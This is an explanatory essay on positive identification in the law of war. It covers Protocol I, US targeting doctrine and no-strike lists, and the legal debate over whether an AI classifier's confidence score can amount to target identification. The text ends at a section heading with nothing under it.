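# Positive identification in the law of war, and why a classifier's confidence score is not identification

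## The rule of distinction, positive identification and confidence scores

Armed forces require positive identification (PID) before an attack. PID is a finding that the person or object they are about to strike is the intended target and a lawful one. It turns the law of war's rule of distinction into something a pilot or gunner can check. That rule permits attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives, which are objects that serve the enemy's military action in ways the law defines.

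Software now helps search for targets. A program sorts camera images, or records of people's phone use and movements, into categories and attaches a number to each answer, which users often read as the chance that the answer is right. In a decision-support system, the program proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve and does not fire by itself. People disagree about whether a high enough number can amount to positive identification, is only evidence for it, or is neither.

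### What the treaty requires

Most of the written law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives.

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An artillery piece meets the first condition by its nature. A school meets it by its use if a headquarters has moved in, and ordinarily stops meeting it once the headquarters has moved out. The Protocol defines civilian objects as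 all objects that are not military objectives. The international lawyers Sassòli and Cameron see an advantage in this negative definition because it emphasises how few things an attacker may strike.

Article 50(1) defines civilians in the same negative way, as anyone outside the listed categories, which mainly cover members of armed forces. Civilians lose their protection only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities.

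The Protocol also contains a presumption of civilian status. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat that person as one. The rule for objects in Article 52(3) is narrower because it covers only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. If an attacker is unsure whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not.

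Article 57(2)(a)(i) also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the objective is military, that it has no special protection and that no other rule of the Protocol forbids the attack. If it later becomes apparent that the objective is not military or has special protection, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

Special protection matters because some people and things may not be attacked even though they belong to the enemy's forces or look as if they do. Soldiers are *hors de combat*, out of the fight, once they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Attacking them is prohibited if the attacker recognised their condition or should have. Medical units and vehicles are also protected, and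 they lose that protection only under strict conditions. A civilian hospital loses it only if it is used for acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian work, and then only after a warning goes unheeded. Posting sentries at the door, letting staff carry light weapons for defence and having soldiers in the wards for medical reasons do not count as harmful acts. An observer overhead could therefore see armed guards and many men in uniform entering a building that nobody may attack. Historic monuments and places of worship also have special protection, as do dams, dykes and nuclear power stations where an attack could release forces that kill many civilians.

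The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it, according to Wikipedia's article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. States outside the treaty must still obey customary international law, the rules that grow out of what states generally do and accept as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross notes that customary rules on the conduct of hostilities exist alongside the Protocol, both for wars between states and for civil wars. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a 2026 legal analysis, describes both the definition of a military objective and the duty to verify as recognised custom.

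It is less clear how much of the rest the United States accepts. *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I*, a review of official American references published in a 2011 yearbook, found no single authoritative list. The presumption of civilian status has been contentious. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts that the Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contains such a presumption. The July 2023 revision adopted presumptions for cases of doubt, according to the lawyer James Schoettler.

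### Two official meanings of positive identification

The Protocol does not use the phrase "positive identification". It comes from military practice, where it has two official meanings.

One belongs to rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and within what limits forces may fight. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in an American handbook for military lawyers, explains that commanders often condense these orders onto a pocket card to help with training and memory. Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq* reproduces the laminated card, dated 31 January 2003, that every American soldier and Marine in Iraq received. The card required PID before any engagement and defined it as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". A soldier without PID was to contact the next higher commander for a decision. The card also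 forbade attacks on anyone who had surrendered or was out of the battle through sickness or wounds. Civilians, hospitals, mosques and national monuments were off limits except in self-defence.

The other meaning appears in the Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction on protecting civilian sites and estimating harm to them. Its glossary defines positive identification as identification "derived from observation and analysis of target characteristics". The methods it lists include recognition by eye, equipment that picks up a target's electronic emissions, and techniques for recognising a target that sends no cooperative reply. It also lists friend-or-foe systems, which send a coded challenge and wait for the right answer, and "other physics-based identification techniques".

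The glossary and the 2003 card describe different findings. The glossary definition includes neither a degree of certainty nor a legal test. A radar operator who determines what type of aircraft a contact is has identified it in the glossary's sense, whether or not anyone may lawfully shoot it down. Under the 2003 card, knowing the type of aircraft would be at most a step towards PID. The card can also be satisfied with less detail. An infantryman under mortar fire from a field can be reasonably certain that the mortar crew is a legitimate target without knowing the mortar's model or the crew's names.

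Both meanings have appeared in the same series of instructions, so they don't divide neatly between soldiers and technicians. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing by its lawyers, quotes an earlier version of the 2015 document. In that version, PID meant reasonable certainty that an object, defined by its function and location, "is a legitimate military target" under the law of war and the rules of engagement. The 2015 glossary gives the physical definition, which it credits to the joint manual on targeting. American targeting procedure still checks compliance with the law of war, in a separate step called target validation. But anyone who claims that a machine can "do PID" needs to specify which definition the machine is supposed to meet.

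The word "target" causes similar confusion. The Joint Staff's glossary defines a target as an entity or object "considered for possible engagement or other action", so something can be on a target list long before anyone has established that it is a lawful target.

### Three questions about a truck

Suppose that a drone's camera picks up a truck on a road. The crew watching the screen have three things to find out.

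The object is a green six-wheeled cargo truck, of a model that the enemy's army drives. An observer can usually tell what kind of thing an object is from its shape, size and heat, and one good picture may be enough.

Identification can depend on whether a vehicle is the same one the crew saw earlier. Suppose a crew watched a truck take on ammunition at a depot an hour ago, lost it in a tunnel, and then saw a truck come out at the far end. Even if the picture is sharp and the truck's model is certain, it may still be the wrong truck. To confirm that it is the same one, the crew need an unbroken track or a distinguishing mark, such as a number plate or a broken tailgate.

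Whether they may attack the truck now is a question of legal status. If the army is using it to carry shells to the front, it is a military objective. If the army sold it last year to a grain merchant who never repainted it, it is a civilian object. These two cases could produce exactly the same image. If the army has reassigned the truck to carrying the wounded, it is protected as a medical vehicle. And if the driver has pulled over and is standing by the road with his hands up, he may not be attacked, whatever the truck's status.

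An answer to one question can help with another. If the crew are sure that this is the truck from the depot, they know a good deal about its status. For some objects, the kind nearly settles the status. A missile launcher, for example, is military by its nature. The status of trucks, houses and people in ordinary clothes is harder to determine.

A person's status can depend on membership in a force. *Rules of Engagement* explains that once the competent American authority has declared a force hostile, troops may engage its members because of their status, without waiting for a hostile act, unless those members are surrendering or out of the fight. A uniform makes membership visible. The Protocol requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they are attacking or preparing to attack. In some conflicts they cannot do so, and the Protocol then requires only that they carry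 their arms openly during and just before an engagement. Between engagements, these combatants may show no visible sign of membership.

The glossary's definition of PID covers the first question about the truck and sometimes the second. The card's definition covers the third, for which the date of the information matters as much as its quality. Just Security stresses that the phrase "circumstances ruling at the time" requires assessing what the object is now. Its analysis concerns a school in Minab, Iran, that a missile struck while American target data still listed the building as part of a naval base. It concludes that a factually wrong classification fails the test of military necessity, however confidently anyone held it. It adds that the United States counts a reasonable, good-faith belief as compliance, so the question becomes what made the belief reasonable.

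### Classifiers, confidence scores and thresholds

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image or a person's data record, to one of a set of categories. Its developers typically show it many labelled examples and adjust it until its answers mostly match the labels. Given a new picture of the road, it produces a category and a confidence score, such as "military truck" with a score of 93%. This score is the probability that the answer is right only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 93% of the answers it scores at 93% are right. People tend to read the score as that probability anyway.

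The threshold is the score above which the system reports a match or proposes a target. At a threshold of 90%, the truck appears on the operator's screen as a proposed target, but at 95% it does not. A false positive is a civilian or civilian object that the system labels a target, and a false negative is a real target that it misses. Raising the threshold generally brings fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse, so whoever sets the threshold, rather than the model, decides which mistake to risk more often.

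How much a correct label establishes depends on the category. If a classifier labels the truck that the army sold to the grain merchant a "military truck", an engineer testing the system may well mark the answer correct, because the truck is a military model. In law the truck is a civilian object, and proposing it for attack is a false positive. Its green paint and six wheels are proxy features, which are associated with lawful targets but do not make an object one. Developers can instead train a model to find a category much closer to legal status, such as "member of an armed group", in phone records. But the model still has only proxy features to work from, and someone had to decide which people in the training examples to label as members.

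### Where people disagree

The case for letting a score count as identification starts from the card's standard of reasonable certainty, which is less than total certainty, and from the fact that human observers also make mistakes. If realistic tests show that a system's answers above a given score are right at least as often as a competent person's, then on this view the score can supply the certainty that the rules demand, and refusing it could mean preferring a less accurate observer. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract legal discussions have tended to treat the certainty an attacker needs as a particular threshold. This helps the argument, because a score seems well suited to comparison with a threshold.

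Critics of this view reply that positive identification is a judgement about legal status, while a classifier's score measures how well an input fits a category. A system could classify the model of a truck correctly every time and still have no information about who owns it today or what is under the tarpaulin. In their view, a higher score makes the category more certain but doesn't establish the truck's legal status.

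Many people favor a compromise in which the machine proposes targets, its score counts as evidence, and a person must make the identification. This fits the design of decision-support systems and keeps someone answerable for the finding. It also assumes that an officer who receives a proposed target with a high score will still look for reasons to reject it.

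## How positive identification is established in United States targeting

American targeting procedure gives officers several chances to reject a proposed target, whether a person or a program proposed it. Most of what is public about the procedure comes from two documents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the doctrine on choosing and attacking targets, which commanders follow unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The Joint Staff's 2015 instruction on no-strike lists and collateral damage, CJCSI 3160.01B, explains where positive identification fits into the procedure.

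The combatant commands, which run American military operations, use a later, classified version of that instruction, 3160.01C, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the 2015 wording on identification is still in force.

### From nomination to target list

The depot where the truck in the earlier example loaded its ammunition is a fixed site, so planners have time to work through all six phases of the targeting cycle. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance, including criteria for identifying targets. The staff then develop and rank possible targets and work out which weapons would have the desired effect. The commander decides which forces to use, units plan and carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. The phases can overlap.

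The depot enters the cycle as a nomination with some basic data. Analysts open an electronic folder on it and record where it is, what it consists of and, most importantly, what it does for the enemy. The Pentagon's manual on this work, quoted in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016), requires a valid target's function to be relevant to the commander's objectives and to satisfy the law of war. In one of the manual's examples, a terrorist network is an adversary and not a target, but a front company that ships weapons for the network would be a target.

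Function is also harder to observe than appearance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish a target's physical characteristics, such as its shape, size and radar reflection, from its functional ones. People or sensors can generally detect the physical characteristics, but the functional ones are "often difficult to discern", and analysts have to infer them from known facts. A satellite image may show the depot's fences, earth banks and loading bays. Analysts then use deliveries, intercepted messages or an informant's report to infer whether it still holds shells.

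The commander may then ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target, which means checking that analysts have described its function correctly. Vetting every target would overload the agencies, so it is meant for those that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or that civilians may also be using. Because vetting is optional, a target can reach the list without an outside agency checking what it is. An unfavourable answer is meant to make the risk and uncertainty clear, but the commander may still keep the target on the list and retains the authority to attack it.

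Validation comes next. Normally, a board checks that the target fits the commander's guidance and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. This is the main point at which the legal status of a target chosen in advance is considered. Military lawyers advise the commander and staff on these questions, but the commander is responsible for validating the target.

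A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on using cluster munitions against it. Listing a target does not schedule an attack on it. The commanders of the air, land and sea forces nominate targets from the lists for a given period, and the joint force commander approves a ranked selection. Some attacks also need approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, for example because they are likely to cause heavy collateral damage or a dispute with a neighbouring state.

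### The Joint Staff's five questions

While planners are choosing a weapon, specialists estimate the harm to people and objects around the target. The Joint Staff builds their method on five questions that someone must answer before forces engage any target. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. Has anyone established PID of the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
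3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians and other noncombatants is the attack likely to kill or injure?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

A footnote to the question about PID states that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. It gives no figures or cases, so it is unclear how large the majority is or what counted as misidentification. A collateral damage estimate offers little protection against this kind of error because it measures harm to the target's surroundings. If someone has mistaken a family's house for an isolated command post, the estimate can correctly predict that the neighbours will be safe but leave out the family in the house.

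The analysis starts with eight steps, and the Joint Staff calls PID the first and most important of them. The process can't continue without it. The analyst next marks the target's outline and then confirms that the target is a valid military one under the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The process can't continue without that confirmation either. Because the two checks are separate, an analyst can't treat a correct identification as proof that the target is lawful. The remaining steps deal with civilian uses of the target, protected people and objects nearby, and hazards such as toxic smoke or flooding.

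Under the instruction, the analyst only has to confirm that somebody has accomplished PID, not make the identification. The 2015 revision reworded the question about PID to reflect this. Under that wording, an analyst who finds a recorded identification need not re-examine the evidence behind it. Commanders, observers, intelligence analysts, attack controllers and weapon operators share responsibility for PID.

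Each combatant command also sets its own PID procedures and requirements for developing and engaging targets, so the sources or level of approval that one command accepts may not be enough for another.

The hard stops also don't apply to every attack. The Joint Staff does not require a collateral damage estimate for direct-fire weapons such as tank guns and heavy machine guns, or for aircraft guns of up to 105 mm. Their crews must still distinguish military targets from civilians, but without this procedure. The estimate doesn't limit self-defence, and a commander should not use it as the sole reason to delay firing on a lawful target.

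### The no-strike list

Staff must also check a target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. The list records places and other entities that forces may not attack, and the combatant commander for the region is responsible for it. Staff can start a list by searching an intelligence database for codes that describe what each facility does. The core codes include hospitals, civilian schools, dams, refugee camps, prisons, religious sites and embassies. A less sensitive category includes homes, markets and food stores. If a site is at risk, a command may add it to the list before verifying what it is.

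A building that is missing from the list is not necessarily a lawful target. It may be a clinic that opened last week, and the Joint Staff tells analysts to look for protected objects that are not on the list. An entry also does not always mean that an attack would be unlawful. Germany made this point in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), noting that an object may be listed for policy reasons. The American list can also include sites because attacking them would damage relations with allies or local people.

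A listed site can lose its protection. If the enemy stores weapons in a school, the combatant commander or a delegate can take the school off the list, recording when and why. Staff then add a second database record that marks the school's hostile use. Forces may attack before this paperwork is done if they are taking fire from the site, or if intelligence confirms its military use and the attack can't be delayed.

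The procedure for restoring protection is weaker. Once a site counts as a military target, the Joint Staff recommends periodic reviews of the intelligence on it but does not require them. If there has been no sign for 12 months that the site is returning to its original function, commands should work with the responsible analysts to delete the protected record and leave only the military one. The analysts keep the deleted record under review, but a year without such signs still strengthens the military label, even if nobody has looked for them. The legal test, however, depends on what the building is at the time of the attack.

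Under the instruction, commands should estimate collateral damage from imagery no more than 90 days old, though the joint force commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no change nearby. According to a footnote, this imagery limit sets no standard for refreshing intelligence databases, so a planner could have a recent picture of the depot and a two-year-old report of what is inside it.

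### Fixed and fleeting targets

The depot is an example of deliberate targeting, in which planners choose a target in advance. The truck is an example of dynamic targeting and leaves them much less time. Dynamic targeting covers targets that planners did not select for the current cycle and usually takes place within the current 24 hours. The truck may already be on a target list, or it may be unexpected. Planners can also prepare an attack on a target such as a mobile missile launcher without knowing when or where it will appear.

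Dynamic targeting follows a sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Operators detect a possible target, work out where and what it is, and keep watching it. They match a weapon to it and get approval, then attack and check the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence as in deliberate targeting but accept that staff may know less about the target. They must still have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for an attack.

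The collateral damage estimate also becomes rougher. A controller on the ground, a forward observer or an aircrew can make a field estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Staff calls this a degraded mode that creates more risk, and wants a certified analyst somewhere in the chain of approval. Even the full method does not account for passing cars or pedestrians whose presence nobody can reasonably predict.

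The Joint Staff requires PID twice, during target development and again before engagement. Weeks may pass between the two checks on the depot, and the second can reveal that the army has moved out. With an unexpected truck, the checks may be only minutes apart and may rely on the same video.

One case in the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, adapted from an article by army officers, shows both checks. In Afghanistan's Sami Ghar mountains in 2003, a task force used intercepted signals, human sources and imagery to identify and track a target, and analysts found a pattern in its activity. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village, and imagery specialists assessed the risk to the surrounding area. The crew of an AC-130 gunship then made their own identification before they received clearance to fire. The account reports eight enemy dead. It doesn't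 explain how the crew recognised the target or how anyone confirmed who the dead were, so it is poor evidence that the checks are accurate.

Allies differ on when forces must repeat the identification. In a reservation to NATO's doctrine, Italy maintained that only dynamic targeting always requires forces to acquire PID during the execution phase, and it placed PID in the "fix" step. On that reading, a pilot sent to bomb the depot could rely on the identification planners had made earlier. The American instruction has no such exception for fixed targets.

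British practice is harder to compare. In *Know Your Enemy* (2019), a doctoral thesis on intelligence standards in American, British and German targeting, Marchant found that the United Kingdom was the most secretive of the three about its military and intelligence operations. British forces have also fought alongside American ones so often that she had difficulty separating the two countries' practices.

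### Combat identification and losing sight of a target

American forces use the term combat identification for the process of characterising detected objects accurately enough to support a decision about engaging them, which includes telling friendly forces from enemy ones. The Joint Staff treats PID as an identification that draws on this process and on the tracking of friendly forces. The accuracy required depends on the decision. For example, a pilot needs much stronger information to fire at an unknown vehicle than to divert and look at it.

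An identification applies to a particular object, so a crew can lose the identification if, for example, a truck enters a tunnel or a group of men put down their rifles and walk into a market. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the term "identifiable time" for how long a target can be recognised as a threat before it becomes indistinguishable from surrounding objects.

A crew that has lost track of the truck must establish PID again before firing, perhaps with help from another aircraft that kept it in view. On the radio, American aircrews report "tally" when they can see the target and "no joy" when they cannot, so the controller knows whether to continue, describe the target again or abort. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022) may contain more detailed procedures, but its distribution is restricted.

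A target's location and surroundings can also change after approval. The Joint Staff warns that nobody can know with certainty where a moving target will be when the weapon goes off. The truck keeps moving between clearance and launch, and while the weapon is in flight. A crew may identify it correctly and still hit it beside a bus that was not there when they received clearance.

### What each method can show

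The Joint Staff's list of identification methods consists mostly of forms of physical observation. The version in the steps for collateral damage analysts also includes biometric devices, which are missing from the version in the instruction's glossary. Pattern-of-life analysis, the study of people's routines at a place over time, is not on the list. Under the instruction, it is used mainly to learn when civilians are present and whether human shields are there willingly. It can also help establish what a building is for. The table shows what each method can contribute to a finding of legal status.

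| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visual recognition, by eye or camera | The type of vehicle, a uniform, or a weapon in someone's hands | Who owns the vehicle, what is under its cover, or why a person without a uniform is armed |
| Electronic support, which detects radio and radar emissions | The type and location of a transmitter, including radars that only armed forces use | Who is using an ordinary phone or radio, and for what |
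| Non-cooperative recognition, such as analysis of a radar echo | The type of an aircraft that sends no identifying signal | Who is flying it and for what purpose, if several operators have the same type |
| Friend-or-foe systems | That an object giving the right coded reply is friendly | Whether a silent object is an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment |
| Biometrics, such as fingerprints or iris scans | That a person matches a stored record | Whether the record is right about the person's role, and whether the person has since surrendered |
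| Pattern of life | Regular visits, deliveries, working hours and the presence of families | The reason for the routine, which fighters and civilians may share |

Some of these methods can nearly settle an object's status. If electronic receivers pick up the radar of an air-defence missile battery, the radar is almost certainly military equipment. Friend-or-foe systems are most useful for ruling out an attack, because a valid reply is good evidence that the object is friendly, but an object that isn't hostile may fail to reply for several reasons.

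More sensors do not necessarily help. If a daylight camera, a heat camera and a radar all confirm the truck's model, the crew still need a different kind of evidence of its status, such as having watched soldiers load it. The instruction gives a clearer example from computer networks, where a website's address can provide PID. The address may identify the site exactly without showing whether it serves the enemy's forces or a hospital.

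The list does not include classifiers. A classifier that labels drone images would probably count as visual recognition, since it works from the same pictures as a human observer. It would therefore have the same gaps in evidence about ownership and use.

### Attacking for membership and attacking for conduct

When the target is a person, what PID must establish depends on the reason for the attack. In status-based targeting, troops attack someone for belonging to a force that an American authority has declared hostile, so PID means determining that the person belongs to that force. If its members don't wear uniforms, analysts may have to infer membership from intercepted calls, informants, meetings and travel. The crew must then establish that the person on the screen is the one the analysts identified.

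Conduct-based targeting responds to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against American forces or others they are protecting, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. In these situations, PID means establishing that this person, and not someone standing nearby, is attacking or about to attack. The soldier doesn't need a name or proof of membership. The general American rules on using force in these situations are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005), which was issued as a secret document.

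The two kinds of finding also last for different lengths of time. If analysts have correctly established that a man belongs to a declared hostile force, troops may attack him while he is asleep, though not after he has surrendered. If a farmer who belongs to no force fires at a patrol, the patrol may shoot back, but that justification ends once he has dropped the rifle and no longer poses a threat. The Joint Staff also limits force in self-defence to what is needed to respond decisively to the hostile act or intent.

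The typical mistakes also differ. A finding of membership can be wrong because analysts have misread a man's contacts. A courier, a cousin and a commander may all phone the same people. A soldier judging hostile intent has seconds to interpret what someone is doing and can get it wrong. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch, and a sharper picture may not show which.

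## The view that a tested score can amount to identification

A soldier who sees a man digging beside a road at night has to infer what the man is doing. Some lawyers and ethicists argue that all identification is inference of this kind, whether a person or a machine does it. If they are right, a classifier could supply the identification that an attack requires, provided tests have shown that its answers above a certain score are wrong rarely enough.

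Two works come close to claiming that a tested score can amount to identification. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, defends autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them. He argues that when forces attack equipment, distinction is often "a simple object recognition exercise", but he does not say that a score is an identification. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, expects that armed forces using AI will turn legal tests into numbers, though he mostly predicts this change rather than recommending it. The full argument also depends on the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller's view that critics should compare machines with soldiers as they really are.

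### From uncertainty to a measured error rate

The argument starts from the fact that attackers are never certain. The law judges them on the information reasonably available when they decided, a principle that Wood traces to a war crimes trial after the Second World War. What the law requires of attackers therefore depends on what they can perceive. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at the men in front of him, so he may have to recognise that some are too badly wounded to fight. The pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench can't see this, so the law doesn't require him to recognise it. Wood thinks the standard for a machine should likewise depend on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

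Humans also identify things by inference from signs. *Beyond the Ban* (Trabucco and Heller, 2022) describes a civilian truck parked where enemy forces are operating. To avoid attacking it unlawfully, a person or a machine must recognise that it is a vehicle rather than a gun position, a truck rather than a tank, civilian rather than military, and loaded with building supplies rather than ammunition.

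Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, adds that the law's categories mostly depend on what an observer can see. A soldier in uniform is a target even if he has no intention of fighting, and one who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. This suggests a reply to the objection about the army truck that now belongs to a grain merchant, since a gunner looking at the same picture as the classifier could not see the change of ownership either. But the reply works only if the gunner has only the picture. An analyst who can ask the unit that watched the truck yesterday has more information.

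People also make serious mistakes. Misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, killing one girl and injuring four. Trabucco and Heller explain that the soldiers expected an attack because there had been others in the area. The soldiers assumed that the girls were men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass, and saw the sickles as guns. Experimenters have found that people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed.

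These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Trabucco and Heller cite the Afghan figure as if it covered all civilian casualties in the war, but CNA counted only those that American forces caused. The figures are also shares of casualties, not error rates. To calculate how often soldiers misidentify people, one would also need to know how often they identify people correctly.

Supporters of the view can point out that engineers can run a classifier on thousands of recorded scenes whose answers they know, and count its mistakes at each threshold. There is usually no such count for an analyst at the end of a night shift. Heller also points out that trainers cannot expose soldiers to a realistic fear of death, which he considers a leading cause of bad decisions in combat. Tests of a classifier don't need to reproduce that fear, because a machine doesn't feel it.

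*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) offers a philosophical reason to care about how an observer reached an answer. In one example, a soldier correctly concludes that someone is a civilian because the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is helping him. The charity also helps fighters, so the soldier was right by luck and his belief was unjustified. If a sound identification needs a reliable method, testing is the obvious way to find one. However, *Normative Epistemology* does not assume that one good sensor is enough. A drone that normally combines its own recognition with a human operator and outside intelligence might have to abandon its mission if it lost contact with both.

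### Putting a number on doubt

Vestner explains how a tested error rate could enter the law. At present, a commander must act in good faith and as a reasonable commander would. A program can't apply that standard until someone has turned it into instructions, so armed forces would have to decide how high a system's confidence score must be before doubt about a target is gone. Vestner gives 80% as an illustration and says the figure could vary with the situation, the target or the possible collateral damage. He sets a minimum of 50%, because below that uncertainty would outweigh certainty. Even 80% would be a weak safeguard, because if the scores are accurate, one in five of the targets that only just pass would be unlawful.

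If the number is explicit, officers can argue about it before an attack, testers can check whether a system meets it, and investigators can later compare it with what happened. Vestner expects allies to share their figures, which could make the law more definite even for attacks that don't involve AI. He also thinks states may resist, because vague rules leave them more freedom. As a precedent, he cites the collateral damage estimate, which already gives commanders a predicted number of civilian casualties. But commanders use that number only to help them decide.

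### Choosing the method that errs less

The last step is to prefer whichever method makes fewer mistakes. Heller argues that forces may use an autonomous weapon in a particular situation if it can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers, without having to reach any fixed standard, and that the state that wants to use it must show that it can. In an earlier article, *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he complained that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and controls his emotions. He proposed replacing the popular demand for "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", which emphasizes people approving a system before its use.

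Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, likewise hold that the law cannot hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than weapons that people operate. Trabucco and Heller go further, arguing that a state that has the more accurate machine must use it, because attackers must take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods of attack.

Wood illustrates this duty with an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians usually work alongside the soldiers. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that choosing the bomb would be illegal, unless the force had a pressing need to save the drone for another mission. This is a good argument for using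 the drone, but it doesn't show that the drone can make a positive identification. Somebody had already identified the building as a military objective, and Wood treats the civilians the drone shoots as incidental casualties of an attack on it.

A simpler example, with invented figures, isolates the question of identification. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use a road, of which 200 are military objectives and 800 are civilian. Analysts examine these vehicles, and so does a classifier at two thresholds.

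| Method | Civilian vehicles wrongly selected | Real targets missed | Civilian share of all vehicles selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 24 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 24 of 184 (13%) |
| Classifier, lower threshold | 8 of 800 | 30 of 200 | 8 of 178 (4.5%) |
| Classifier, higher threshold | 4 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |

At the lower threshold, the classifier makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the analysts do. Anyone who accepts the analysts' selections as positive identification then has to explain why the classifier's are not. At the higher threshold, the classifier selects even fewer civilian vehicles but misses 20 more targets than the analysts do. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight a commander gives to each kind of mistake, which cannot be determined by testing.

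The comparison assumes that both methods face the same conditions, including the weather and the time available, and that the analysts have the other intelligence they would normally use. It also assumes that the mix of vehicles in the test matches the mix on the real road, because a larger share of the selections will be wrong if targets are rarer there. Finally, it assumes that the testers know the error rates for this task, so their answer key must record which vehicles were lawful targets, not which were army models.

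Forces could also require both methods to agree. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) sets out the possible outcomes when either the operator or the machine can prevent an attack. Protection fails only if both mistake something protected for a target. In the example, if the two methods' mistakes were unrelated, the analysts and the classifier at its lower threshold would on average wrongly agree on fewer than one civilian vehicle, but requiring agreement would also exclude 64 real targets. Their mistakes would probably be related, though, since the same green paint can mislead both.

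### Warships, radars and fighters without uniform

The view is most convincing where recognising the kind of object nearly settles whether forces may attack it. Heller expects machines to outperform soldiers first in the air and at sea, and accepts that in close fighting in dense cities this may take decades or never happen. Wood notes that nobody could reasonably mistake a civilian ship for a combat ship. Missile defences, which navies have used for decades, aim at objects that can only be hostile, and other weapons home in on radar signals. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) similarly notes that weapons designed to attack equipment can often rely on very distinct markers, and argues that there is less need to regulate them. In such tasks, a tested score for "warship" is almost a tested score for "military objective".

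There are exceptions even here. Wood acknowledges that a radar-seeking missile may hit a civilian radar and that some anti-tank weapons may attack farm or construction machinery. His claim that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners is true of many fighters but not of transport planes. A warship's crew may also have surrendered, which they can signal by lowering the ship's flag. For situations that a machine can't handle, Trabucco and Heller favour letting it attack only unquestionably lawful categories of target, even if this makes it less useful.

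Schmitt and Thurnher contend that forces could lawfully use a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants, for example against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. Their argument is about where to use a weapon. It depends on someone having established that no civilians are there, and a classifier's score adds nothing to that finding.

Fighters without uniforms are much harder to identify. Wood accepts that it will probably be practically impossible for a machine to tell them from civilians when no fighting is going on, and adds that people can't either. His cautious solution is to treat everyone as a civilian until they take a direct part in hostilities. The machine would look for people using weapons in a way that makes them lawful targets, such as aiming at soldiers. Carrying a weapon would not be enough, because civilians in some conflicts have to arm themselves.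 The machine would therefore miss many lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone and people who lay roadside bombs, although all may be lawful targets. Heller also concedes that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

None of this supports using a score from phone records to identify someone as a member of an armed group. Vestner thinks it plausible that armed forces will define in advance which patterns of behaviour count as taking part in hostilities. He compares this to "signature strikes", in which attackers target people whose activities fit a profile without knowing who they are. But he gives no error rates for such profiles, and the argument from testing depends on them.

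### The premises that opponents deny

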